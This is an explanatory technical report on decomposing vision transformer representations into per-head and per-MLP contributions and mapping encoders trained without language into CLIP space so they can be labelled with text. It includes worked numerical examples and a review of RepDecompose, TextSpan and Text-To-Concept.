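# Describing the components of vision models trained without language by mapping them into CLIP space

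## What is being translated, and why it needs translating

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector of several hundred numbers, called the picture's representation. Other programs use the representation to classify the picture, search for similar ones or find the objects in it. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network produces the representation. One approach is to work out what each internal part of the network adds to the representation and describe that addition in words.

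CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, makes the second step easy. It was trained on images with captions, and its image and text vectors share one space, so a researcher can compare a part's output directly with a sentence. Most other encoders were trained on images alone, or on images with class labels such as "bookstore" or "Samoyed". These encoders have no text encoder, so their vectors can't be compared directly with sentences. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) proposes learning linear maps (matrices) that carry the vectors of five such encoders, DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, into CLIP's space, where they can be compared with text.

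### How a vision transformer builds a representation

All five are vision transformers or close relatives. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies the transformer, the standard architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of fixed width, 768 in the "Base" size, and a learned position vector marks the patch's location. The network also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image, and its state after the last layer serves as the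 image's representation, so information from the patches has to reach it to be included.

Attention moves information into the class token. In an attention head, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, the head takes the inner product of the class token's query with every token's key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, 12 in the Base model, and a final matrix maps their combined output back to full width. An MLP block, which is a two-layer network, then processes each token separately. The encoder's components are these heads and MLP blocks. The Base model has 12 layers, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

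Attention layers and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it:

$$z'_l = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1})) + z_{l-1}, \qquad z_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_l)) + z'_l$$

Here $z_l$ holds the token vectors after layer $l$, MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the attention layer and LN is LayerNorm, explained below. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The class token's final state is the sum of its starting vector and what every attention layer and MLP block added to it. Each component's term in this sum is its direct contribution, which leaves out any effect the component has through later ones. For example, a head in layer 3 may matter mainly because heads in layer 9 use its output, but its direct contribution doesn't include that effect.

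The only complication is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. When LayerNorm acts on a component's input, it only changes what that component computes, and the components' outputs still add up to the total. But the network also applies LayerNorm to the final total. This step is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so normalising the sum gives a different result from summing the normalised parts. The solution is to run the network on an image, record the mean and standard deviation, and treat them as constants for that image. LayerNorm then scales every term in the same way, so the result can still be written as a sum.

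### How CLIP puts images and sentences in one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each ends in a matrix that projects its output into a common space, CLIP space. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes, for all $N^2$ combinations of an image with vector $a$ and a text with vector $b$, the cosine similarity

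$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which depends on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths. The loss raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step sets every image against tens of thousands of wrong captions. An image vector can only win that contest if it points the same way as the sentences people write about such images. CLIP can then classify without any further training: put each class name into a sentence, encode the sentences, and pick the one most similar to the image.

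Earlier contrastive methods put a non-linear network between the encoder and the space where the comparison takes place. Radford and colleagues simplified this to a single matrix after noticing no difference in training efficiency. The matrix is essential for anyone who wants to break the encoder down into components, because applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results.

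### Reading CLIP's parts with text

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, put these facts together. Write $P$ for the final projection matrix and set aside LayerNorm, which they handle as described above. The vector $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ of an image $I$ becomes

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[z_0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}_l]_{\text{cls}}$$

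where "cls" marks the class token and $c_{i,l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ writes on account of token $i$, after projection. Add up the tokens and you have the direct contribution of a head. Add up the heads and layers instead and you have the contribution of a place in the image. Every summand already lies in CLIP space, so its inner product with a text vector measures how far it pushes the representation towards that text, and these inner products add up exactly to the inner product of the whole image with the text. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced components by their average over a dataset, they found that nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, and they labelled the heads of those layers.

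The additivity is exact, but the meaning of a single term in the sum is less certain. CLIP's training compared only whole image vectors with whole texts, and nothing in the loss requires one head's output to resemble the embedding of a sentence. The evidence that many heads are readable is empirical. Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the images that scored highest on a head's labels, and these images mostly showed what the labels described.

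They produced the labels with an algorithm called TextSpan. Its aim is a small set of texts whose directions account for as much as possible of the variance in a head's output across images. No formula gives the best set, so TextSpan picks one text at a time:

1. Collect the head's direct contribution for each of many images. Encode a large pool of candidate texts with CLIP, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
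2. For every text, take the inner product with each image's head output, and compute the variance of the results across images. Select the text with the highest variance.
3. Remove the selected direction from all head outputs and all text vectors.
4. Return to step 2 until the set has the desired size.

A toy example shows why step 3 is included. Suppose a head writes vectors with two coordinates, redness and roundness, and its outputs on four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool holds three texts.

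| Text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after step 3 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red image" | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "a tomato" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "a round object" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

"A red image" is selected in the first round. Ranking the texts by their initial scores would put "a tomato" second, but most of its score came from redness, so "a round object" scores higher once redness is removed. The two selected texts together explain all the variance. The example also shows that a label describes an axis. Two of the four images lie at the opposite end from red, and they contribute as much to the choice of "a red image" as the red ones do.

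To build the real pool, Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write general image descriptions, then asked it for more of the kinds they noticed, such as colours and letters. This gave 3,498 sentences. They named one head a shape head because its top texts were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". The name is a human summary of a list, and some lists are hard to summarise. Another head's top texts were "Picture taken in Hungary", "Image taken in New England", "Futuristic technological concept" and "Playful siblings". That head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right words, or the head may only make sense together with others.

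### The encoders that have no text side

None of this carries over directly to the five encoders that Balasubramanian and colleagues studied. The table lists the versions they used, with their CLIP model for comparison.

| Encoder | Training images | Training signal | Words tied to its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (ViT, Base, 16-pixel patches) | ImageNet | class labels | ImageNet class names |
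| Swin (Base) | ImageNet | class labels | ImageNet class names |
| MaxViT (Small) | ImageNet | class labels | ImageNet class names |
| DINO (ViT, Base, 16-pixel patches) | ImageNet, labels unused | agreement between views of one image | none |
| DINOv2 (ViT, Base, 14-pixel patches) | LVD-142M, 142 million images | agreement between views, plus hidden patches | none |
| CLIP (ViT, Base, 16-pixel patches) | part of LAION-2B, web images with text | matching images to captions | any sentence |

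DeiT is the simplest of these models. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the ViT architecture and showed that it could learn well from ImageNet alone, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. A linear classifier on the class token predicts the label, and the model is trained to reduce the error of that prediction. An optional variant adds a second token trained to reproduce the label predicted by another network, which is also one of the 1,000 classes.

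Swin and MaxViT also learned from class labels but have a different internal layout. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restricts attention to small windows of 7 by 7 patches and shifts the window grid in every other layer so that information can cross the window borders. Between stages, Swin merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one token of twice the width. MaxViT, as *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023) describes it, combines convolution with two kinds of attention, one within local blocks and one over a sparse grid that spans the image. In both models, a vector written by an early layer passes through further operations before it reaches the output, so even splitting the output into direct contributions takes work, which Balasubramanian and colleagues automated.

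DINO, described in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), uses no labels. It trains two copies of one architecture, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same image. The teacher receives only two large crops, while the student receives those and several small ones, eight by default according to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026). Each copy turns its class token into a distribution over a long list of scores that don't correspond to any named concepts, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output keeps the two copies from giving the same answer for every image.

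Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, added a second objective, in which the student must predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. They gathered the training images by searching 1.2 billion web images for ones similar to the images in curated datasets such as ImageNet, without using captions or metadata. They trained the smaller DINOv2 models, including the Base size, to imitate the largest one, which also involved no text.

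The inner product of a DINO head's output with a CLIP text vector is meaningless, even where the two have the same number of dimensions, because each encoder's own representation space, its native space, has its own unlabelled axes. Rotating DeiT's final representation by any angle, and its classifier to match, leaves every prediction unchanged, and the first layer of DINO's scoring network could absorb a rotation in the same way. Nothing in training therefore pushes an encoder to put "red" or "round" where CLIP puts it. The classifiers of DeiT, Swin and MaxViT do supply one named direction per ImageNet class, but each class is a kind of thing, so a head that responds to a colour or texture could show up only through the classes that share it.

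The components' outputs therefore have to be translated into CLIP space before they can be described, and such a translation may not exist. CLIP provides a target for the whole image but none for an individual head of another network, so it is unclear whether matrices fitted to whole-image representations can also translate the contributions of individual components.

Even a map that fits well could change what the vectors mean. If it stretches some directions more than others, a head that mostly encodes shape might seem to encode texture. CLIP space may also be unable to represent some of what DINOv2 encodes. Oquab and colleagues argue that text supervision limits what an encoder retains, because a caption only approximates an image and may leave out pixel-level detail.

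The remaining question is whether CLIP's specialised heads, for shape, colour, counting or location, have counterparts in these encoders. The heads might come from training on captions, which often mention such properties. But they might equally come from the architecture or the images, in which case an encoder trained without language should have them too.

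## Splitting an encoder's output into component contributions

For DeiT or DINO, the split mostly means writing the residual stream as a sum, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP. Swin and MaxViT also require following each term through the steps that rearrange, merge and average tokens. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with a function called RepDecompose. It uses the computation graph, a record that deep-learning software can keep of every operation it performs on an image and that operation's inputs. RepDecompose works backwards from the end of this graph and returns a list of vectors that add up to the representation.

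### Working backwards from the output

At every point in the graph, RepDecompose has to express an array of numbers as a sum of pieces. What it does depends on the operation that produced the array:

- If the operation is an addition, the function splits both inputs and joins the two lists.
- If it is a linear operation on one input, such as multiplication by a learned matrix, the function splits the input and applies the operation to every piece. This works because a linear $f$ satisfies $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$.
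- If it is a linear operation that removes a dimension, such as a sum over tokens, the function first separates the pieces along that dimension, so it returns one vector per token instead of their total.
- If it is non-linear, the function stops and returns the array as a single piece.

Many layers also add a learned constant after the matrix multiplication. This constant doesn't come from any particular piece, so RepDecompose assigns $1/n$ of it to each of the $n$ pieces.

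An attention head multiplies its attention weights by its values, and both depend on the image. The weights come from a softmax, which is non-linear, so the function keeps the recorded weights fixed and splits only the values. The result describes the head's output given its attention weights, but does not explain the weights themselves.

### One block with small numbers

In a small example, an encoder has a single block with two heads that each work with two numbers. The class token enters the block as the vector (1, 1, 0, 1), and the only other token is a patch token.

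1. Head 1 gives the class token a weight of 0.25 and the patch a weight of 0.75. Their values are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the head computes 0.25 × (4, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 4) = (1, 3). Head 2 computes (2, 0).
2. The layer concatenates the two results into (1, 3, 2, 0). Concatenation doesn't look like a sum, but padding with zeros turns it into one: (1, 3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2, 0).
3. The layer multiplies by its output matrix and adds a constant. Let the matrix have the rows (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and let the constant be (2, 0, 0, 0). Head 1's piece becomes 1 × the first row + 3 × the second, or (1, 3, 0, 1). Head 2's becomes 2 × the third row, or (0, 0, 2, −2). Each head takes half the constant, which gives (2, 3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2, −2).
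4. The class token now stands at (1, 1, 0, 1) + (2, 3, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 2, −2) = (4, 4, 2, 0). The MLP block reads this vector and writes, say, (2, 2, 0, 2). A non-linear function sits inside the block, so the MLP's output stays in one piece.
5. The total is (6, 6, 2, 2). Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so the final LayerNorm (with a learned scale of 1 and a shift of 0) produces (1, 1, −1, −1). RepDecompose treats the 4 and the 2 as constants. There are four pieces, so each one loses a quarter of the mean, which is 1, from every entry, and is then divided by 2.

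| Piece | Before LayerNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −0.5, 0) |
| Head 1 | (2, 3, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0) |
| Head 2 | (1, 0, 2, −2) | (0, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5) |
| MLP block | (2, 2, 0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum | (6, 6, 2, 2) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

Both columns add up, and they would for any numbers.

Head 1's output, (1, 3, 0, 1), splits further into (1, 0, 0, 1) from the class token and (0, 3, 0, 0) from the patch. The token-level contribution $c_{i,t}$ is the part of component $i$'s direct contribution that comes from token $t$, and summing over $t$ gives $c_i$. Heat maps that show which part of an image a head responded to rely on this split. However, $t$ refers to a token at the component's input. By the tenth layer, the token at a patch's position also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other patches, so a token-level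 contribution shows which late-layer token the information came from, but only roughly where it was in the image.

Giving every piece an equal share of the mean is a convention that Gandelsman and colleagues had already used for CLIP. One could instead subtract each piece's own mean, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Head 1 would then be (0.25, 0.75, −0.75, −0.25), and the four pieces would still add up to (1, 1, −1, −1). The two versions of a piece differ by the same amount in every entry. This difference lies along a single direction in the 768-dimensional space of a Base model, so the choice should rarely matter for a label.

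### What freezing the scale costs

Freezing the standard deviation has larger consequences, because the standard deviation would change if a component were missing. Without head 1, the total in the example is (4, 3, 2, 1), with a standard deviation of 1.12, and LayerNorm turns it into (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). Adding head 1 back lowers the first entry of the output from 1.34 to 1, even though its contribution to that entry in the table is +0.5. Head 1 raises the entry directly, but it also increases the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides everything else.

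The toy head is a large part of the total, so the gap looks worse than it would in a network with over a hundred heads, but it can still be large in real networks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each head of GPT-2 Small adds to the score of the correct next word, once with the scale frozen and once by subtracting the head's output before the final LayerNorm. GPT-2 Small is a language model with the same shape as a Base vision transformer. Over 1,000 text sequences, the frozen version was off by an average of 49% of the true effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was zero in a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm caused all of it.

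That figure is for one output score of a language model, so it can't simply be carried over to DeiT. It does show that the frozen sum describes how the finished vector divides into parts but doesn't predict what the vector would be without one of them. That description is mostly enough for attaching words to a head. On any one image, LayerNorm divides every component of the class token by the same number, so freezing that number doesn't change the direction of each contribution. Freezing can only make some images count for more than others when a method computes variances across a dataset.

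### Windows, merging, pooling and convolutions

DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 fit the worked example almost exactly, with more layers. Swin and MaxViT differ in four ways.

The software restricts attention to Swin's windows or MaxViT's blocks and grids by sorting tokens into groups before attention and returning them to their original positions afterwards. This rearrangement is linear, so RepDecompose can apply it to each piece separately. Attention weights between tokens in different groups are zero.

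Neither model reads its output from a class token. They average over all positions instead, so a head's contribution has to take in what it wrote everywhere. A Swin model that receives a 224-pixel image ends with a 7 by 7 grid, which makes $M = 49$ positions. Leaving out constants, the contribution of token $t$ through head $h$ in the last stage is

$$c_{h,t} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\sigma_p}\,\alpha^{h}_{p,t}\; v^{h}_{t}\, W^{h}_{O}$$

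where $\alpha^h_{p,t}$ is the weight that position $p$ gives to token $t$, $v^h_t$ is the token's value, $W^h_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix, and $\sigma_p$ is the recorded standard deviation at position $p$ (for a model that normalises before it averages). A class-token encoder needs only one term of this sum, the one where $p$ is the class token.

"Direct contribution" has a slightly different scope in DeiT and Swin. In DeiT, an MLP block processes 196 patch tokens as well as the class token, but only its output at the class token counts as direct. Its output at the patch tokens reaches the representation only through later heads, if at all. In Swin, the block's output at every position enters the average.

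Patch merging affects the components that come before it. To merge four neighbouring tokens, Swin concatenates their vectors and multiplies by a matrix that halves the length of the result. With zero-padding, this is again a sum:

$$[x_1; x_2; x_3; x_4]\,W = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + x_4 W_4$$

Each corner of the group has its own block of the matrix, so if a head writes the same vector at the top left and the bottom right, the two copies can point in different directions in the final representation. The decomposition handles this correctly, but it means that the same vector from an early Swin head does not have one fixed meaning at every position.

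MaxViT's convolution blocks are the only part that RepDecompose does not split. Each one counts as a single component because it contains non-linear functions and adds its output to the running total as an MLP block does. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that a finer split might exist. When a convolution block also shrinks the grid, the running total bypasses it through average pooling and a matrix. Both are linear, so the contributions of earlier blocks can still be separated.

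RepDecompose therefore works on a variety of architectures, as long as nothing non-linear acts on the running total itself. ResNet, an older convolutional design that OpenAI also used as an image encoder for CLIP, breaks that condition because it applies a function that sets negative numbers to zero after every residual addition. Working backwards from the output, the procedure would stop at the last of these functions. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore had to derive a different sum. They took the activations of the last convolution block as given, without dividing anything before it, and split only the attention layer that pools them. This gave one term for every pair of a neuron (a channel of the last block) and a head. When they replaced each pair's output with a multiple of one fixed direction, accuracy on ImageNet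 stayed at 70.7%, while the same replacement for whole neurons reduced it to 66.9%.

### How many components, and how much room each has

Splitting everything would produce too many vectors to study. A Base vision transformer with 197 tokens and 144 heads has 28,368 token-level contributions per image from its heads alone. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore went no finer than heads and MLP blocks for most of their analysis, and split only the last layers, where an attention layer and an MLP block count as one layer each. They added up everything earlier in a single vector:

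$$z = c_{\text{init}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

| Encoder | Layers split | Heads | MLP blocks | Convolution blocks | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, DINO, DINOv2 | 10 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 5 | none | 65 |
| Swin | 12 | 2 × 32 + 4 × 16 = 128 | 6 | none | 134 |
| MaxViT | 20 | 4 × 24 + 4 × 12 = 144 | 8 | 4 | 156 |

The head counts for Swin and MaxViT follow from the standard Base and Small layouts, in which later stages have more heads, and they match the published totals. The counts also imply that the decomposition extends back across a stage boundary in both models. Swin's last stage has two attention layers, so four of the six decomposed attention layers come before a patch merging step.

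For DeiT, $c_{\text{init}}$ includes the starting vector, 84 heads and seven MLP blocks. For Swin Base, it includes 248 of the 376 heads. The justification is that the early layers contribute little directly to the output, which Balasubramanian and colleagues checked by removing layers. But no method that works on these components can describe an individual head in DeiT's first seven blocks.

Each head can also write in only a limited set of directions. In the worked example, head 1 could produce only combinations of the first two rows of the output matrix, whatever the image. In a model with 768 numbers per token and 12 heads, each head works with 768 / 12 = 64 numbers, so its output lies in a space of at most 64 directions, plus a constant. (The shares of the bias and the mean, which LayerNorm rescales for each image, can add at most two more fixed directions.) *Interpreting Language Model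 Parameters* (2026) notes that heads in language models likewise read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream. Swin's heads are narrower, with 32 numbers each, but a head that comes before a patch merging step can still reach up to 4 × 32 = 128 directions of the final space, because the step uses a different block of the matrix for each corner.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) argues that the subspaces of an attention layer's heads overlap, although twelve heads with 64 directions each could divide the 768 dimensions between them without overlap. It reports that only 74.7% of the dimensions of an attention layer's output (ranked by how much the output varies along them) reach 1% of the largest one's strength, against 100% for MLP outputs. Across the five attention layers that Balasubramanian and colleagues split, overlap is unavoidable because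 sixty heads with 64 directions each share 768 dimensions.

This limit affects how to interpret some results. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of every late head in CLIP's Large model with its projection onto 60 texts chosen by TextSpan, and held all other components at their averages. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. But the heads of that model also have 64 directions each, so any 60 different vectors would come close to filling the space, which partly explains the small loss. The texts also beat random vectors at every set size tested, including sets of only ten, which is better evidence for them.

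### Leaving out indirect effects

With the attention weights and LayerNorm scales held fixed, a head's values are a linear function of its input, so RepDecompose could continue through the head into earlier layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues prevent this by cutting the graph at the input of every component. Without the cut, RepDecompose would also return terms such as "head A's output, as moved by head B". A Base model has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could form such a term, and $13^{12}$ (about 23 trillion) chains of any length with at most one head per layer.

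Counting only direct contributions makes the problem manageable, and it also determines which component is credited with a piece of information. If a head in layer 3 detects fur in a patch and a head in layer 9 copies this to the class token, the direct contribution belongs entirely to the layer 9 head. Labeling that head "fur" accurately describes what it writes, but readers can easily mistake the label for a claim about where the network detects fur.

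The clearest evidence that this matters comes from CLIP, whose MLP blocks have almost no direct effect on the representation. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt traced the effects of single neurons in those blocks through later attention layers. They found that these indirect effects are significant for neurons in the moderately late MLP layers of a 12-layer model, though each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A list of direct contributions would show almost no effect from these neurons.

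*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of language models, ranks three effects that a direct score misses by how badly they affect early heads. The final LayerNorm's rescaling matters least because it is about the same for all heads. Later attention heads matter more because they can amplify or cancel what a head wrote, and when they cancel it, the direct score can even have the wrong sign. Later MLP blocks matter most because they may turn a head's output into something relevant only after a non-linear step. The paper holds that a learned linear map could in principle correct for the first two effects, though for later attention this is true only if the later heads' attention weights are held fixed, since those weights also depend on the earlier head's output. No linear map can correct for the MLP blocks. The same restriction applies to any matrix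 that maps a component's direct contribution into CLIP space.

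## Fitting one linear map for the whole representation

A year before RepDecompose, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) showed a simpler way to connect an encoder trained without language to CLIP's words. It fitted a single linear map from the encoder's final representations to CLIP space, without splitting the encoder into components. Feizi is an author of both papers. Most later translations build on this one.

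### The regression

Fitting the map needs pictures but no captions. Any picture can go through both encoders, which gives one vector in the encoder's native space and one in CLIP space, and each such pair is a training example. Write $f_s$ for the source encoder (DeiT, say) and $f_t$ for the target, CLIP's image encoder. The map is the matrix $W$ and constant vector $b$ that minimise the average squared error over a set of images $D$:

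$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\|W^\top f_s(x)+b-f_t(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Moayeri and colleagues mostly used the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, whose space has 512 dimensions, so fitting the map amounts to 512 ordinary linear regressions, one per CLIP coordinate, with the source encoder's coordinates as the predictors. Text is used only after the fit.

Least squares has an exact solution. If $C_{ss}$ is the covariance matrix of the source coordinates (assumed invertible) and $C_{ts}$ holds the covariances between target and source coordinates, then

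$$W^\top = C_{ts}\,C_{ss}^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar f_t - W^\top \bar f_s$$

where the bars denote averages over the images. The map therefore depends on the images only through the means and covariances of whole representations.

The constant $b$ makes the map affine rather than strictly linear. Moayeri and colleagues restricted it to this form because a more flexible function could change the meaning of the representation it translates. Suppose an encoder has one coordinate for red and one for round, and CLIP has a direction for tomatoes that is high only when both are present. A neural network trained as the map could compute "red and round" and match CLIP closely, but the label "tomato" would then describe a feature created by the map. An affine map can only add weighted coordinates and a constant, so a red car would score halfway to a tomato. The resulting poor fit correctly reflects what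 the encoder's output contains.

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the map minimally changes the content of a representation, but restricting the map to be affine doesn't guarantee this. An affine map can amplify a direction along which the source representation barely varies, or delete one along which it varies a lot. Some deletion is unavoidable for the encoders in this report. DeiT's Base model has 768 dimensions and Swin's has 1,024, so a matrix into 512 dimensions must send at least 256 independent directions of the first and 512 of the second to zero.

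### Fitting it in practice

Moayeri and colleagues passed ImageNet's training images through both encoders and saved the vectors. They then fitted the map by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts $W$ and $b$ after each small batch of images. They used a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, which slightly shrinks the weights at each step. The fit converged after about six passes over the data.

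Before fitting the map, Moayeri and colleagues multiplied each encoder's vectors by a constant so that the variance of the entries became 4.5. This step was crucial because some encoders produce vectors whose entries vary so little that limited numerical precision spoiled the fit. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change what a linear map can express.

Fitting the map on a random fifth of the training images, about 256,000, gave roughly the same accuracy as fitting it on the full set. Using images from only a third of the classes worked about as well, which suggests that the map is more than a lookup table from ImageNet classes to CLIP vectors. However, these experiments mapped into the space of a SimCLR ResNet, another encoder trained on images without labels, so the fractions are only a rough guide for CLIP.

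### Two measures of fit

The first measure is the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target vectors that the map predicts. Pooled over all coordinates, and computed on images that played no part in the fit, it is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_x \left\|W^\top f_s(x)+b-f_t(x)\right\|^2}{\sum_x \left\|f_t(x)-\bar f_t\right\|^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the map does no better than always guessing the average vector.

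The second measure is how well the target model's own classifier works on the mapped vectors. Moayeri and colleagues called the classifier's accuracy on these vectors aligned accuracy. Retained accuracy is aligned accuracy divided by the classifier's accuracy on the target model's own vectors. When the target model is CLIP, the natural classifier is the set of text vectors for the class names.

The two can differ. For example, four images could have the target vectors (10, 1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, −1), with a classifier that only checks whether the second coordinate is positive.

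| Map | Output for the four images | $R^2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first coordinate correct, second always 0 | 0.99 | 50% (chance) |
| B | first coordinate always 0, second correct | 0.01 | 100% |

Map A captures nearly all the variation but none of the information the classifier uses, while map B captures almost none of the variation but all of that information. A map can therefore have high retained accuracy even if it loses most of what the representation contains, as long as the classes stay separated.

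Moayeri and colleagues tested 27 models in six families: ordinary ResNets, ResNets trained to withstand adversarial changes to the image, vision transformers trained on class labels, ResNets trained without labels, vision transformers trained without labels, and CLIP models. All except the CLIP models were trained on ImageNet. The set included small versions of DeiT, Swin and DINO, but neither MaxViT nor DINOv2. For many pairs of models, $R^2$ exceeded 0.6, and it was highest between models of the same family. Many of the models mapped well into CLIP's space, even though CLIP was trained on different images and with a different training signal.

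Vision transformers trained on labels often retained more than 100% of the target's accuracy, which is possible because retained accuracy also depends on the source encoder. If DeiT separates the ImageNet classes better than the target does, the target's classifier can classify DeiT's mapped vectors more accurately than the target's own. A figure above 100% therefore doesn't mean that the translation is perfect.

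Mapping in the other direction, from CLIP to the other models, retained much less. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the relatively small number of dimensions in CLIP's space, since regression gets harder with fewer predictors. Small vision transformers have the same problem when mapped into CLIP. They have 384 dimensions, so the mapped vectors can vary in at most 384 directions, however many images are used, while CLIP's can vary in 512. Moayeri and colleagues call this regression under-determined, which isn't quite right, because ImageNet has far more images than the 384 coefficients needed for each output coordinate. The limit doesn't affect the encoders that Balasubramanian and colleagues studied, which all have more dimensions than CLIP's space.

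They also ran the regression on each model's top 40 principal components, the directions along which its representations vary most. They measured how much of the map's weight lay close to the diagonal, where each component of one model predicts the component of the same rank in the other. For the leading components, most of the weight lay there within the CLIP family and two of the ResNet families, but not within the vision transformers trained on labels, which include DeiT and Swin. These transformers' representations still map onto one another, but the map has to mix the main directions.

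### Naming what a mapped representation contains

To get a vector for a concept, Moayeri and colleagues put its name into sentence templates such as "a bad photo of the ...", encoded the sentences with CLIP's text encoder and averaged the results. Cosine similarity then measures how close the concept vector is to any mapped image. They tried mapping the text vectors into the vision model's own space instead, but this worked less well, possibly because CLIP's space is smaller.

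They first checked the map by looking at images. They mapped a DINO-trained ResNet's representations into CLIP space and ranked ImageNet classes by how similar these were to the text "in a tree". The top classes were ones whose members often appear in trees, and the highest-scoring images in those classes clearly showed them there. For "red food", American lobster ranked high, and the lowest-scoring lobster images showed uncooked lobsters.

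Zero-shot classification tests how well the map works. The encoders had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 0.3% as many images as CLIP's training set. The CLIP model that supplied the text vectors had about 80 million parameters and served as an upper bound. On a task with 17 broad categories such as salamander, turtle and lizard, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 6%. But the test images came from ImageNet classes and the map was fitted on ImageNet, so the test was close to the data used for fitting.

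Most encoders did only slightly better than chance at recognizing photographed house numbers and handwritten digits. A ResNet trained to withstand adversarial changes did about twice as well as the others on the handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not distinguish digits because doing so is of little use on ImageNet. The map could also be the cause, because ImageNet images may contain too few digits for the regression to learn where CLIP places them. Training a classifier on the unmapped features would help separate the two explanations, since the map would be at fault if that classifier could recognize the digits.

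Most encoders beat CLIP at naming colours, and Moayeri and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP's vision transformer may be less sensitive to colour. The evidence is weak because the test set contained only 11 images, each a plain patch of a single colour, so a single error changes the score by about nine points.

A second experiment gave worse results for colour. Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet images in ten classes, labelled for 28 attributes such as colours and parts of objects. They scored each attribute by the cosine similarity between its text vector and an image's mapped ResNet-50 representation. They then computed the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Parts of objects did best, with nearly perfect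 scores, and colours were the least reliable. So we may be able to name a plain orange patch from a representation but still be unable to use it to pick out an orange object in a photograph.

They also trained a linear classifier on the 28 similarity scores alone, and it identified the ten classes with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels. The AUROC figures are better evidence that each score measures its named attribute, because 28 numbers taken from a good representation can separate ten classes even if they measure something else.

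### Turning class vectors into words

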